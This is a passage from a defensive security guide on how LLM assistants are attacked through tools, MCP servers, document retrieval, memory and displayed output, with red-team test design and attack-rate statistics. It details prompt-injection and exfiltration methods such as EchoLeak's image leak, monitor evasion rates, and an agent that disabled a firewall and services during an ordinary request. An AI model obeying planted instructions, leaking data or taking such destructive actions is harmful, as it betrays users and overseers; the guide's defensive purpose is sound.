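Narrower credentials won't stop Route A. The company gave the assistant permission to read and send email because employees wanted it to do both.

### Harmless tools in a harmful combination

Attackers can exploit ordinary tools by combining them. Invariant Labs found a way to copy a user's chats to a stranger using one tool that lists chats and another that sends messages. Tenet makes the same point about Sentry, Cloudflare and the monitoring service Datadog. In each case, one agent could both read text from outsiders and act on the company's systems.

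Teams that approve tools one at a time can easily miss these combinations, and checking every pair soon becomes impractical as functions are added. The company assistant has five functions: reading email, searching documents, creating tickets, saving notes and sending email. If text can pass from any function to any other, there are 5 × 4 = 20 combinations to check, and with 30 functions there would be 870.

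A quicker method is to record whether outsiders can write what each function returns, whether the function exposes confidential data, and whether it can send data out or change something. A reviewer can then look for any agent whose functions together have all three properties. The company assistant has all three through its mail tools alone. The team could split the work so that the model that reads incoming email can't send any, or let the assistant write drafts that the employee has to send.

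Tenet recommends blocking outbound network access by default and requiring a person to approve every command. Blocking the network is the stronger measure because it doesn't depend on a tired employee reading the approval window closely. An email assistant needs some outbound access, so its developers would have to restrict where it can connect instead. Tenet also advises companies never to let an agent follow instructions in the data it reads. This is the right goal, but nobody can guarantee that the model itself will comply.

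Combinations of tools can cause harm without an attacker. In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the open-source agent OpenClaw a basic request to diagnose a security problem. The agent changed the firewall and stopped services until nobody could reach the system. Each step looked reasonable given the one before it. A reviewer should therefore test a new combination of tools with ordinary requests as well as hostile ones.

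### Arguments that reach a shell or database unchecked

The model writes the arguments of each tool call, and some tools insert them directly into a command for another program. Suppose a tool searches log files by building a command for the shell, the program that runs typed commands. The shell treats certain punctuation marks as the start of a new command. If the model copies a search term from an email, the sender may have included a second command in it, which the shell would then run.

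Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite a study that found 19 flaws of this general kind, which let an attacker run code, across 11 frameworks for building LLM applications. The study's researchers had working exploits. The count shows that the mistake occurs in software many developers build on, but it isn't a failure rate for tools in general.

Injection through tool arguments is one of the few weaknesses here with a reliable fix. A tool can use parameterised queries for a database and start other programs directly, with a separate list of arguments, instead of going through the shell. Reviewers can find the fault by tracing each argument from the model's output to the last program that uses it. Checking that an argument is text isn't enough, since a hostile command is also text.

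A tool that handles its arguments safely still has to check separately whether the action is allowed, because a correctly parameterised query can delete the wrong customer's record.

Applications should treat values from a plugin's server with the same suspicion. The MCP guidance describes a malicious server that supplies a false web address for login. An application that opens the address through the shell might run a command hidden in it, and one that fetches any address it is given might expose services inside the company's network. The guidance requires applications to reject dangerous types of address and never to open any address through the shell.

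### What the July 2026 revision of MCP changed

The 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol made application and server developers responsible for enforcing more of the security. In earlier versions, the application and server opened a session, and every request carried the session's identifier. Each request is now self-contained, so any copy of a server can answer it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This removes the risk that someone steals a session identifier.

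A server may need to keep data between requests, such as a half-written ticket. It can give the model an identifier called a handle, which the model sends back with later calls. The project's post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) release candidate presents this as an improvement because the model can read the handle and pass it between tools. But this also puts the handle in the model's context, where an injected instruction could lead the model to disclose it.

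Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that a handle obtained this way is a valid credential, but this is true only if the server accepts the handle from anyone who presents it. The official guidance forbids that. Under the guidance, servers must verify every request and should tie each handle to the user who received it. A reviewer can test the ticket plugin in a few minutes with two employee accounts. If the second employee can open the first employee's draft by presenting the draft's handle, the vendor has made the mistake Kale describes.

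Other changes create similar duties:

- **Questions to the user:** A server can now question the user only while it is handling a request, so a compromised server can't interrupt without warning. To continue afterwards, the application sends back a record of the unfinished task. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, in *The New MCP Specification*, note that the server's developer has to check that nobody has altered this record, and that the specification sets no standard method.
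- **Request headers:** Each web request now names the tool in a header, which lets a gateway (a checkpoint for network traffic) apply rules without reading the rest. An attacker could name a harmless tool in the header and a dangerous one in the body. Servers must reject such a mismatch, and a reviewer should confirm that they do.
- **Login responses:** Applications must check which login service issued a response, to prevent an attacker from passing off one service's response as another's.

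Zavodchik and colleagues' main point is that a server can support the new version of MCP and still omit the checks that make it safe. They work for Akamai, which sells protection for this kind of traffic, but the point follows from the protocol's design. The model also still reads tool descriptions and results as one run of text, so the new version doesn't prevent the attacks that Invariant Labs and Tenet demonstrated.

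### How common are the flaws?

Agent skills are packages that add abilities to an agent. Deng and colleagues cite a large audit of them by Liu and others, which found security vulnerabilities in about 26% of community-contributed tools. The figure combines several kinds of vulnerability, and a vulnerable skill isn't necessarily malicious, but the rate is high enough that a team shouldn't assume a community plugin is secure because many people use it.

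Other counts measure exposure, not break-ins. Kale reports that the internet-scanning company Censys found 12,520 MCP services reachable from the public internet in late April 2026. The scan could not count servers inside private networks, and a reachable server may still require a login. Kale also cites OX Security's estimate that one design flaw in how local MCP servers communicate put up to 200,000 servers at risk.

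Tenet found 2,388 organisations with Sentry keys that would accept a false report. The attack also requires a coding agent that reads Sentry's reports and can run commands, so the number of vulnerable organisations may be much smaller. Tenet's claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable to its August attack may also be too high. Coker reports that 42% of them use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog, but using either product doesn't mean that a company has connected it to an agent that can change its systems.

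Some evidence suggests that attempts are rising. SmarterArticles reports that the security company Check Point detected about five times as many indirect injections in May 2026 as in March, approaching 1% of the prompts it observed. This count requires the same caution as other counts of attempts, and Check Point's customers may not be typical.

These figures don't measure the chance that a particular plugin will harm a particular company, so a team learns more about its own risk by examining the plugin in the system where it will run.

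### What a review of a tool should examine

The company assistant's team could review the ticket plugin with the checks below, most of which come from the attacks and faults above. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, also covers logging and lifecycle management in its guidance on MCP security, which is a reason to plan the plugin's removal before installing it.

| What to examine | What the reviewer does for the ticket plugin |
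|---|---|
| Authors of the output | Lists everyone who can write text in a ticket, including customers and the vendor's staff |
| Description | Reads the full text that the model receives and looks for instructions about other tools |
| Changes | Alters the description on a test server and confirms that the assistant refuses the tool until someone approves it |
| Credentials | Compares the token's permissions with the plugin's functions, then tries a token meant for another service |
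| Combinations | Checks which confidential data the assistant can read and whether a ticket or email could carry it out |
| Arguments | Follows each value from the model's output to the shell, database or web request that uses it |
| Handles | Tries to open one employee's draft ticket from another employee's account |
| Approval window | Confirms that it shows the whole ticket and its destination, including text that needs scrolling |
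| Logs | Confirms that an investigator could recover the description, context and arguments behind a ticket |
| Removal | Disables the plugin, revokes its token and checks that the assistant can no longer call it |

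## How are retrieval, memory and displayed output exploited?

Restricting the company assistant's tools would not stop Route B, the forged contract in the shared documents, because the attack only needs the document search to add a passage to the context. Memory can add false text to the context in the same way. The code that displays replies can also leak confidential data, even if the assistant has no permission to send email.

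### How a document reaches the model

Before anyone asks a question, the application prepares for retrieval by copying the documents it can search and splitting them into passages, typically a few paragraphs each. An embedding model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and the application stores the embeddings in an index. Developers train embedding models to give similar numbers to passages on similar subjects.

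When the employee asks about the laptops, the application embeds the question too and looks for the passages closest to it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Here q is the question's embedding and p is a passage's. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom corrects for the size of the numbers. A score near 1 suggests that the question and the passage cover the same subject, and a score near 0 that they have little in common. The application inserts the k highest-scoring passages into the context, and the developers choose k.

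An attacker has to get through every one of these steps. They need write access to something the application indexes. They also need to keep the false claim close to the words that make it relevant, since splitting could put them in different passages. The passage then has to rank in the top k, and the model has to rely on it even if genuine passages disagree. *ToxicRAG* (2026), which describes an attack that plants one document per question, notes that success requires both retrieval and adoption:

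P(success) = P(passage retrieved) × P(model adopts the claim, given retrieval)

If a planted passage reaches the context in 80% of searches and the model adopts its claim in half of those cases, the attack succeeds in 40% of searches.

A planted passage can easily rank high because similarity measures subject matter, not truth or authorship. In PoisonedRAG, a 2025 attack by Zou and colleagues, the attacker starts the passage with the expected question. For attackers who can't predict the exact wording, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, suggest sorting a public collection of office emails into topics and scoring each draft by its mean cosine similarity to likely requests. They designed this for attacks on an agent's memory, but it would also work on a document search that uses the same measure.

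A planted passage can also do damage by displacing a genuine one from the search results. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) points out that this happens before the model follows any instruction. If the system retrieves five passages and an attacker's five rank highest, the model never receives the real contract.

### Instructions and falsehoods

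A planted document can contain an instruction, a falsehood or both. Restricting tool calls can limit the damage from an instruction, and a detector might recognise it as a command, but neither defence helps against the false date in Route B.

Reviewers therefore need different controls for falsehoods. NVIDIA's AI red team recommends tightly controlled, authoritative document sets for subjects such as human resources. The company could do the same with signed contracts by keeping them in a folder that only the legal team can edit, and having the assistant take contract terms only from that folder. Showing the source of each answer also helps, as long as the employee can tell the official folder from a guest's upload.

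### How few documents an attacker needs

Zou and colleagues reported that PoisonedRAG succeeded about 90% of the time with five planted passages per question, in collections of millions of texts. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a reproduction by J. Lin in which the success rate fell as the store grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. It also cites a test in widely used application frameworks, where normal-looking reference content led five open models to give harmful answers in most attempts.

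The number of genuine passages that answer the same question probably matters more to Lin's result than the size of the collection. Size alone can't explain the result, because the original attack worked in far larger collections. Ten emails that confirm the real date might push a forged laptop contract out of the top k, while a thousand extra documents about office furniture would barely compete with it. In many companies only one or two documents cover a given supplier's deadline, so Route B may face little competition however large the shared folders are.

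The published rates also assume that the attacker can plant documents. *ShieldRAG* (2026), which proposes a defence, states this assumption and also assumes that the attacker understands how the system retrieves and generates answers. The rates measure what happens after someone gains write access, which may be the hardest step in attacking a folder that only three lawyers can edit. *ToxicRAG* also counts a hit when the search returns any planted document, even one written for a different question, so its retrieval rate could be too high.

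### Documents the user should not see

Retrieval can leak a confidential document without any attack. For example, an employee might ask how the company sets pay, and the search might return a passage from a salary file that the employee has no permission to open. The answer may be accurate, but the application has failed to apply the file's permissions.

NVIDIA's red team, which has assessed dozens of AI applications, commonly sees retrieval expose documents to users who shouldn't have access, in three ways. The permissions may already be wrong in the original document system, and the index copies the mistake. The application may read every document through one access token with broad permissions, without preserving the record of who can open which file. Or the index may be slow to pick up permission changes, so an employee who lost access in the morning can still find the text that afternoon.

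The mistake in the original system can be the hardest for employees to notice, because an overshared file can sit unopened in an obscure folder for years. A search by meaning finds it as soon as someone asks a related question.

The application should filter passages by the employee's permissions before adding any text to the model's context. For the most sensitive folders, it can check permissions in the original document system during each search instead of relying on a copied list.

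The red team also often finds that too many people can write to the store. If the index includes an employee's email, anyone who knows the address can add to the index by sending a message. NVIDIA concedes that this is hard to fix, since employees want summaries of their email. It suggests keeping external email as a separate source and letting users choose whether to search their own documents, their organisation's documents or everything. The company assistant could then search only internal documents when asked about contract terms, but still read outside messages when asked to summarise today's email.

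### One email, many later conversations

An ordinary injection usually lasts only as long as the conversation that contains it. In Route D, the false supplier address outlasts the conversation because the assistant saves it as a memory note.

Torres and colleagues tested attacks of this kind, which they call GhostWriter. Their example uses a colleague's address instead of a supplier's. Across five agents and four models, the agents stored about 98% of the planted memories, and about 60% took effect when a later request called for them. The high storage rate is not very surprising, because agents with long-term memory tend to record every interaction, and the tested agents had nothing to screen out an attacker's claims.

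Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, set a harder test. An attack counted as a success only if the agent saved the falsehood, its reply gave the user no sign of this, and the falsehood changed its behaviour in a new conversation. The attacker could send one email and got no feedback. To write the emails, the researchers trained a small model against a practice agent of their own, then tried the results on real agent software with 56 falsehoods they had kept out of the training:

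| Agent and model | Scheduled inbox check | User asks for a summary |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |

Scheduled checks were riskier because nobody was waiting for a reply, so the agent often had no reason to write one. Five simpler, handwritten attacks never succeeded on either of these models, so a team that tried only those would have concluded that the agents were safe.

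The percentages overstate the danger of an arbitrary falsehood. Zhang and colleagues placed each of 200 candidate falsehoods directly in the memory of an OpenClaw agent running GPT-5.4, then drew both the training and test cases from the 108 that changed its behaviour. They also used a language model to judge success, and newer models have since replaced the ones they attacked.

Their emails started in a local server's mailbox, so the test didn't include spam filters. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) describes a July demonstration of this kind of attack that did include them. The researchers connected a victim's inbox to an agent through Google sign-in and sent emails from an account they controlled. The emails passed the normal spam filters, and in more than half of cases the agent saved the attacker's instructions without warning the user. Spam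 filters look for signs of bulk mail, fraud or malware, which a polite note about a changed address doesn't have.

### Defences for memory

Zhang and colleagues tested three existing defences, and none was reliable. A detector that inspected incoming email missed 92% of the attacks. A model trained to ignore instructions in outside text still saved the falsehood 49% of the time. A monitor that audited the agent's actions missed 93% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40% of those on the Claude agent.

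Having the user's request also tell the agent to report what it had checked and done was much simpler and exposed the attack more effectively. With this added, complete success on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 fell from 75% to 1.8%. The agent still saved the falsehood in 68% of cases, but it usually told the user. On Sonnet 4.6 the attack still worked 23% of the time, so the application shouldn't rely on the model to report what it saved. The ordinary code that runs every memory write can show the user the new note and the email it came from, whatever the model's reply contains.

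Torres and colleagues propose a policy that limits what the agent may save and a screen that checks each note before it re-enters the context. They report that the combination greatly reduces successful attacks and makes the agent only slightly less useful. A company should measure the loss of usefulness for itself, because a policy strict enough to block a false change of address may also block a real one.

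Where a note is stored also matters, because some agents load certain memory files into every conversation and search the rest only when they seem relevant. Zhang and colleagues trained their attacker to target the files that always load, since a note there reaches the agent whatever the user asks. The company assistant could reserve these files for text that the employee has typed or approved.

When users share an agent's memory, any of them can also attack the others by planting misleading memories. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites MINJA, an attack that planted memories with 98.2% success using only ordinary queries. Torres and colleagues object that the attacker must be able to talk to the agent, which an outsider usually can't. The objection holds for an assistant that keeps each employee's notes separate, but not for one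 that shares a single memory across a department.

Some attackers have a commercial motive. Microsoft (2026) observed numerous real attempts to plant product recommendations in an assistant's memory through web links that open the assistant with a prompt already filled in. A user who clicks such a link submits the attacker's words as their own request. A rule that trusts notes from the user and distrusts notes from email would therefore accept the planted recommendation. To guard against this, the approval window should show the exact text before the assistant saves it.

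### How a displayed reply leaks data

Chat windows display links and pictures that the model writes in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting. To show a picture, the browser requests it from the web address in the model's reply. An injected instruction can lead the model to write a picture address on the attacker's server with confidential text appended to it. The browser's request then delivers that text to the server's log, even if the server returns no picture.

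A link works the same way, but the user has to click it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw of this kind that a researcher found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in February 2024. A phishing email led Copilot to search the user's inbox and put the results into a link as invisible characters. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon dealt with a similar weakness in Amazon Q for Business by no longer displaying links.

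NVIDIA reports that security researcher Johann Rehberger published the Markdown technique in mid-2023, but that its red team still finds the weakness in new applications. NVIDIA's preferred fix is a content security policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images. It also advises developers to show the whole address before a link opens, strip links and formatting code from replies, and, as a last resort, turn off such content altogether.

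A browser policy can't stop every leak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that researchers reported to OpenAI in June 2025. Hidden text in an email led the agent to collect data from a Gmail inbox and leak it by visiting a web address that contained the data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers might have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, and there is no evidence that anyone used it against the public.

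Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), a security vendor's digest, lists two variations from July. In one, Claude leaked details from its memory one letter at a time by following alphabetically arranged links. In the other, Rehberger used control codes in an agent's output to make the macOS Terminal look up an internet address containing the data. A review of only that agent's web version would have missed this attack.

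Another output problem, running code the model has written, is first on the NVIDIA red team's list. Developers often add this ability to draw charts or do calculations, but an attacker can then use an injected prompt to run their own code inside the application. The red team recommends having the model choose from a fixed set of permitted functions, or running the code in an isolated environment if there is no alternative. The company assistant doesn't run code today, but letting users ask it to "make a chart of late deliveries" is the kind of change that would introduce code execution.

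### EchoLeak, from email to image

EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, combined weaknesses in retrieval, the model and the display. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public accounts.

The attacker first sent an employee an ordinary-looking email. Microsoft ran a classifier to catch injected prompts, but it missed this one because the email was worded as a request to its human recipient. The employee didn't have to open the email. Copilot could search the employee's mail and files, and when the employee later asked it about a confidential matter, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email into the same context as the company's internal documents.

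The model then followed the email's instructions to pick out sensitive details from the context and write them into a web address in its answer. Another instruction was not to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, so the answer didn't show where the instructions had come from.

Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so the attacker had to extract the data through its displayed replies. Microsoft's software removed outside links from replies, but it recognised only the usual Markdown form, in which the address follows directly after the link text. The attacker used the reference form, which puts the address further down the page, so the link stayed in the reply and the attack could work with one click.

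Replacing the link with an image removed the need for a click, because the browser loads images automatically. Copilot's content security policy blocked images from unknown sites, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams service that fetches previews of other web pages. The attacker pointed the image at this service and included their own address as the page to preview, so the service passed the data on to them.

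Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June. It reported no known attacks on customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

The Copilot flaw from 2024 had already used an email, an automatic search and a link to reach the same kind of data as EchoLeak, although Reddy and Gujral write that such attacks were "largely considered theoretical" before EchoLeak. EchoLeak removed the need for a click, which had been the employee's only chance to notice the attack.

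Fixing any one step would have broken the full attack, but some fixes are more reliable than others. A better classifier or stricter labels on outside text would still have relied on a model to handle the text correctly. Removing the Teams service from the list of permitted image sources would have stopped the automatic leak even if the model had been completely fooled. Reddy and Gujral's comparison of defences supports this, but it is theoretical because they didn't reproduce the attack.

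EchoLeak adds a route, Route E, that is missing from the company assistant's threat model. An email from an outside correspondent leads the assistant to display an image whose address contains confidential text. Blocking every email to strangers would stop Route A, but the team could still lose the same data through Route E.

### What a review should examine

A reviewer can do most of these checks with test accounts, a harmless false fact and a web server that the team controls. If a test phrase appears in the server's log, that proves data can leak this way without exposing any real data.

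| Component | Check | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Document store | List everyone who can add text to the index, including guests and people who send email | The list includes outsiders, but the threat model treats the documents as internal |
| Document store | Add a false contract date to a test folder and ask about it in several different wordings | The assistant repeats the date without showing which folder it came from |
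| Document store | Remove an employee's access to a file, then search for its contents from that employee's account | The search still returns the text |
| Document store | Delete a test document and repeat the search | Its passages remain in the index |
| Memory | Email the assistant a false fact, then ask about it in a new conversation | The fact has persisted, and no notice showed the employee what the assistant saved |
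| Memory | Find out which notes load every time and which users share them | Text from outsiders can enter a note that loads every time or reaches other employees |
| Memory | Delete the email behind a note and try to trace the note | Nothing records where the note came from |
| Display | Have the assistant output a test image and link in each form that the display accepts | The team's server receives a request for the image, or the link hides its full address |
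| Display | Look up what each permitted image site does | One of them will fetch any address it receives |
| Display | Repeat the image and link tests in every place that shows replies, such as the phone app, email previews and terminals | One of them lacks the protection that the web version has |
| Display | Search the code for places that run the model's output as a program | The output runs with access to the application's files or passwords |

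## How does a threat model become a set of tests, and how are the results measured?

If a reviewer emails the company assistant a false fact and the fact persists, the team knows the attack can work. To find out how often it works, the team needs a repeatable test. The team can turn each attack route into a test by deciding where the attacker's text enters, what the attacker wants, what counts as success, and how many attempts to make.

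### From a route to a test

In Route A, the entry point is an email from an outside account, and the attacker's goal is to get mailbox contents sent to an outside address. To test whether the attack succeeds, the team can put a made-up phrase in one message of a test mailbox, then look for that phrase in mail arriving at an outside address the team controls. Ordinary code can search for the phrase, so nobody has to interpret the assistant's reply.

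One attempt consists of a planted email and a request to summarise the day's mail. The team should restore the mailbox and the assistant's memory between attempts, because a note saved during attempt 12 could otherwise cause a success in attempt 13.

The test should also record how far each failed attack got. The email may never have entered the context, the model may have ignored it, or the model may have asked to send the message and the application refused. A reviewer needs to distinguish these cases, even though they look the same to the employee. If the application's refusal stopped every attack, loosening that permission later will expose the model's weakness.

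The team also needs some runs without an attack. Otherwise, if the assistant sometimes misreads contract dates on its own, the team could wrongly attribute those errors to the forged contract in Route B.

### Threat snapshots

Running the whole assistant for every attempt takes time. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, propose testing one call to the model instead. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the context of a single call holds everything it will use to choose the next step. A team can save that context, add an attack and run the call as often as it likes. They call this a threat snapshot, and it specifies:

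- **Agent state:** what the system does, and what it is doing when the attack arrives
- **Context:** the complete text the model would receive without the attack
- **Attack insertion:** a function that puts an attack into the right place in that text
- **Scoring function:** a rule that rates the model's output from 0 to 1 by how closely it matches what the attacker wanted

One of their ten examples resembles Route C. A user of a desktop chat program has added a third-party weather tool and asks for the weekend forecast in Rome. The attack goes in the tool's description, which is in the model's context along with the user's email address and the earlier conversation. The scoring function measures how much of the conversation the model copies into a "notes" field when it calls the tool, so a partial leak gets a partial score.

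To decide which snapshots to build, a team lists attack vectors (the ways an attack can reach the model) separately from objectives. The vectors are the user's own words, uploaded documents, files in a search index, memory entries, tool results and tool descriptions. The objectives are to steal data, insert content such as phishing links, manipulate decisions, deny service, compromise tools or systems, and get round content policies. The team then builds a snapshot for each pairing that makes sense in its system. The company assistant's first four routes fit the scheme like this:

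| Route | Vector | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| A | Tool result (the email) | Steal data |
| B | File in a search index | Manipulate decisions |
| C | Tool description | Steal data |
| D | Memory entry that began as an email | Compromise a tool, by giving it the wrong address |

Six vectors and six objectives make 36 pairings, and these routes cover four. Many of the other pairings don't make sense for this assistant, but some do. For example, the threat model has no route yet that pairs a tool result with denial of service, though a customer could write a ticket that leads the assistant into a long series of pointless searches.

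Route D needs two snapshots, one for the email that leads the model to save a false address and one for the later conversation in which the model uses it. Bazinska and colleagues suggest scoring such a chain by its lowest snapshot score, which they describe as a lower bound on the risk because attackers may have other routes. But the chain itself can't succeed more often than its lowest score. If the model saves the false address in 10% of attempts and uses a saved address in 10% of later conversations, the attack works in 1% of attempts (0.1 × 0.1), while the lowest score is 10%.

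A snapshot tests only the model. It starts with the planted document already in the context, so it can't show how often the search would retrieve that document, as Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge. It also ends with the model's output, before the application decides whether to carry out a tool call. If the search retrieves the forged contract 40% of the time and the model then relies on it 25% of the time, the attack works 10% of the time, but a snapshot would measure a 25% success rate. Snapshots make it easy to try many attacks, and the team can then run the most successful ones through the complete assistant.

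### How Microsoft's red team chooses what to test

A list of pairings can easily produce more tests than a team has time to run. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team chose its targets in more than 80 operations on over 100 products from 2021 to October 2024.

The red team describes each attack with its own threat model scheme. For Route A, the scheme would read:

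| Part of the scheme | Route A |
|---|---|
| System | The company assistant, with its tools |
| Actor | An outside correspondent |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Indirect prompt injection by email, with the steps needed to reproduce it |
| Weakness | The model follows planted text, and the application sends mail to strangers without asking |
| Impact | Confidential correspondence leaves the company |

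The red team takes its tactics and techniques from MITRE's ATT&CK and ATLAS catalogues where it can. The actor can be an attacker or an ordinary user, since either can set off a harmful failure. The "weakness" row is the most useful for directing review because it lists what someone has to examine and fix. An attack can exploit several weaknesses, each of which may need several fixes.

Impact comes last in the scheme, but Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting there and working backwards to the paths that could cause it. They report that this makes an operation more likely to find problems that matter in practice. The impact depends on how the company uses the system, so the same model is riskier when it summarises patients' records than when it helps with creative writing.

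The model's abilities also narrow the choice of tests. Some large models can read instructions disguised in base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, but trying these on a small model that can't decode them would waste effort. Greater ability can also make a model more vulnerable, since a model that is better at following instructions may be better at following an attacker's.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend trying simple attacks first and aiming them at the whole system. In one operation, the red team wrote all its prompts by hand. It used prompts in a less common language to discover a product's internal functions, planted an instruction that led the model to write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. In another product, an outdated video-processing library let a malicious file reach internal services, a flaw that a test of the model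 alone would have missed.

These lessons are one team's conclusions from experience, and simple attacks can miss weaknesses that stronger ones find. Zhang and colleagues' handwritten memory attacks all failed on models that a trained attacker's emails often fooled. A simple attack that succeeds reveals a weakness with little effort, but if simple attacks fail, a testing team needs to try stronger ones before it can say much about the defence.

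### Fixed attacks, automated attackers and people

| Kind of test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of attacks | Whether known attacks still fail after a change to the system | How the system copes with an attack written for it |
| Automated attacker | How often many variations succeed, including rare failures | That no attack exists, if its search finds none |
| Human experts | Attacks that depend on understanding the system and its users | A stable success rate, because skill and effort vary |
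| Adaptive attack, by software or people | Whether a defence survives someone who studies and responds to it | How likely a real attacker is to make that effort |

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how much a fixed set of attacks can miss. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes its tests on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. It also worked in simulated workplaces it wasn't designed for.

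Automated adversarial testing usually involves three models. An attacker model writes an attack, the target responds, and a grader model classifies whether the attack worked. The attacker can use the result to write its next attempt. Microsoft's red team built PyRIT, an open-source program, to automate this kind of work, but still relies on people to decide which risks matter and to judge specialised content.

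In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are repeatedly proposed, scored and revised, with the promising ones kept each time. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. One defence repeats the user's request after any outside text so that the model keeps following it. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against defences of this type, but an adaptive search exceeded 95%. The successful attack presented the malicious task as something the assistant had to do before it could finish the user's task.

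Attackers also do better when they know how a defence works. The MELON defence runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless summarising task. If the model makes the same tool calls in both runs, the outside text probably caused them. An automated search beat MELON 76% of the time without knowing how it worked. With full knowledge, the search found attacks that triggered no tool calls during the summarising run, and it succeeded 95% of the time. The company assistant's red team should therefore know about every filter and permission, since hiding them would mainly test how well they stay secret.

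On a selected subset of Nasr and colleagues' tests, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Those participants came from a competition with more than 500 entrants, so a company that hires two experts shouldn't expect the same coverage. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, while the reverse was much less common. A team that wants a demanding fixed set of test attacks should therefore collect them from the most resistant models.

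Even a strong adaptive test can show that a defense is broken but not that it is secure. If the attacks don't succeed, the test can only, as Nasr and colleagues put it, "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

### From one attempt to many

If a red team succeeds in 4 of 200 attempts, it estimates the success rate per attempt, p, as 4 / 200 = 2%. The earlier calculation for a planted email with a 1% chance of success works for any p. If attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is:

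P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 2% and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

Some attackers need more than one success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts the chance that an attack works at least once in k attempts with the chance that it works every time, which is pᵏ if each attempt has probability p of working. An attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in five attempts but only a 3% chance of working in all five. The chance of at least one success suits an outsider who can keep emailing the assistant unnoticed, while the chance of succeeding every time suits an attacker whom a single failure would expose.

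A red team with no successes still can't conclude that p is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

After 100 failed attempts, the upper 95% confidence bound on the attack's success rate is about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who also made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, so the test is only weak evidence that the system would withstand that attacker.

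The bound also covers only attacks like the ones the team tried. Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge to hack an email assistant in which about 6,000 attempts failed. The formula gives an upper bound of 0.05%, but Willison warned that these failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would also fail. He advised against deploying a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

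### Why attempts are rarely independent

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that one result tells nothing about the next. Real tests often break both assumptions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan:

| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
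|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

We would expect this gap if some targets are much easier than others. Suppose an attack has a 4% chance per attempt against half of a company's tasks and no chance against the rest. The average is 2%, so the formula predicts 87% success after 100 attempts. But the attack reaches 98% on the vulnerable half and 0% on the other, for an average of 49%. CAISI saw a similar effect when it repeated five hijacking tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas 25 independent attempts with a uniform 57% chance would almost certainly have succeeded at least once on every task.

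Calculating a separate rate for each task avoids this problem but can underestimate the chance of success. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used the first 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests to predict the results of 1,000 attempts. The simple method assumed that a request with no success in 100 attempts would never succeed, so its predictions tended to be too low. Its average error was 12 percentage points.

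Their own method, which allows for small but non-zero chances, had an average error of 1.7 points. It fits a curve to the spread of success rates across requests, then predicts how the share of successful requests, S, will grow:

S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n / N)^α

Here n is the number of attempts made on each request, N is the larger number of attempts to predict for, and α comes from the fitted curve. If attacks have succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 attempts each and α is 0.4, the formula predicts 84% after 1,000.

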